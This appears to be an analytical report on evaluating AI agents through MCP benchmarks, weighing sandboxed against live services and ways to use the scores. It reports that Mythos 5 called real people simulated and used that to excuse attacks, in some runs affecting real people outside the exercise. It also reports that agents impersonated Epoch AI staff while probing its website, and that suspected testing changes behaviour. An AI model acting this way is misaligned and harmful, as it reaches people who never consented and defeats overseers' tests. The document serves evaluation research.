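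Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the model often had poor grounds for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers have such a file. The model used its belief that nobody was real as an excuse for harmful behaviour. But in the follow-up experiments, models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the newer Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models. Suspicion can therefore make a model look worse or better in a test than it would be in real use.

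A model's beliefs also do not determine its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on during its long run, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

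### Whether real services reduce suspicion

Real services plausibly make a test more convincing. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to use realistic tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that the model is being tested.

The incident shows that connecting a model to real services does not ensure that it treats them as real. Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still described real people as simulated. But this is a single case, and it is unusual because the exercise included a simulated network, which gave the model some reason to expect other parts to be simulated. The follow-up experiments cannot settle the question either, because Järviniemi and colleagues ran all of them in simulation and excluded GPT-6 Astra from one set for identifying the simulation too often.

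To check whether live services make tests more convincing, an evaluator could connect one version of the same MCP tools to a live service and another to a private copy with the same tool schemas. The evaluator would give a model harmless tasks in both versions, with similar data, and compare how often it suspected a test. Since models do not always write down their suspicions, the evaluator should also examine their internal activity where the developer allows it. If the two rates were about the same, there would be little reason to accept the risks of a live service to make a test more convincing.

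Those risks are considerable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that none of these actions caused real-world harm. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes how, in October, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation tried to find weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data.

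The UK AISI exercise was a hacking test with the usual safeguards off, so an ordinary MCP benchmark should be much less dangerous. But an agent with a live email or code server can also reach people who never agreed to take part. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed its test design.

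For most safety tests, a sandboxed server is better because the agent's messages stay inside the test. Some models will notice the sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 also said this when it was dealing with real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test, and a more realistic sandbox may not fully solve that problem.

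### What developers and evaluators do now

Developers already use a mixture of tests. Anthropic's June system card included MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon scores. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's card for Mythos 5.2, which includes a capability report from the nonprofit evaluator METR and tests by UK AISI. The card also covers cybersecurity, biology, attempts to escape a sandbox and resistance to prompt injection, in which text from a tool or website contains hidden instructions for the agent.

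One biology exercise in that card shows what expert grading can add. Thirteen of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But the graders found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. An MCP test could have checked whether the model retrieved the research, but probably not whether that research was relevant.

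When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the model's use of a computer screen. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pass rate alone would not have shown the time saved, which may matter more to a user than seven extra points.

Independent evaluators divide the work similarly. Scale AI runs a standard MCP test on many models. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety have people grade finished work, and UK AISI looks for dangerous behaviour. For their broader study of unsanctioned attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight recent models. Each approach produces evidence that would be expensive or impossible to collect with the others.

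### Three ways to use MCP scores

An organisation could use MCP tests as the main basis for its decisions, give them the same weight as other tests, or use them only to find out why an agent fails.

| Policy | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main basis | A known job on known MCP servers | Mistaking skill with those tools for general ability |
| One part of a set | Choosing or releasing a model for varied work | Higher cost, and results that disagree |
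| Diagnostic only | Improving a model or its scaffold | Ignoring direct evidence about work done through MCP |

The first policy makes sense for a narrow purpose. A company that wants an agent to book meeting rooms through its own MCP server should test candidates on a copy of that server. The company can repeat each task several times and check that the agent leaves other people's bookings alone. A high score on such a test is close to direct evidence that the agent can do the job, while a high score on a general leaderboard is much weaker evidence and a poor reason to give the agent other work.

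For broader decisions, the second policy fits the evidence better. MCP-Atlas gave similar scores to two models whose results on freelance projects differed almost twofold, and a pass rate cannot show whether an agent leaks credentials. Averaging the set's results would let a high pass rate make up for a serious safety failure. A minimum standard for each test avoids this. For example, a model that leaks a key in 20% of its runs fails the safety standard no matter how many tasks it completes.

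Human grading need not add much cost. A developer can run an automatic MCP test on every version of a model and pay people to grade only the last few candidates. This works as long as the automatic test does not screen out a version that people would have preferred, so the developer should occasionally send a low-scoring version to the human graders too.

Using MCP tests only as a diagnostic would give developers less reason to train for the score. It would also use one of the harness's strengths, since an evaluator can change the tool descriptions or the search component and rerun the same tasks. But many people now use agents through MCP, and success on realistic MCP tasks matters to them in its own right.

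Better data on how well MCP scores predict other work would make it easier to choose between the first two policies. An evaluator could test 20 or more models on both an MCP benchmark and a set of human-graded projects. The MCP scores would have to predict which of the leading models did better on the projects, since almost any two benchmarks would rank strong models above weak ones. They would also have to keep predicting this after developers had begun to train for the test.
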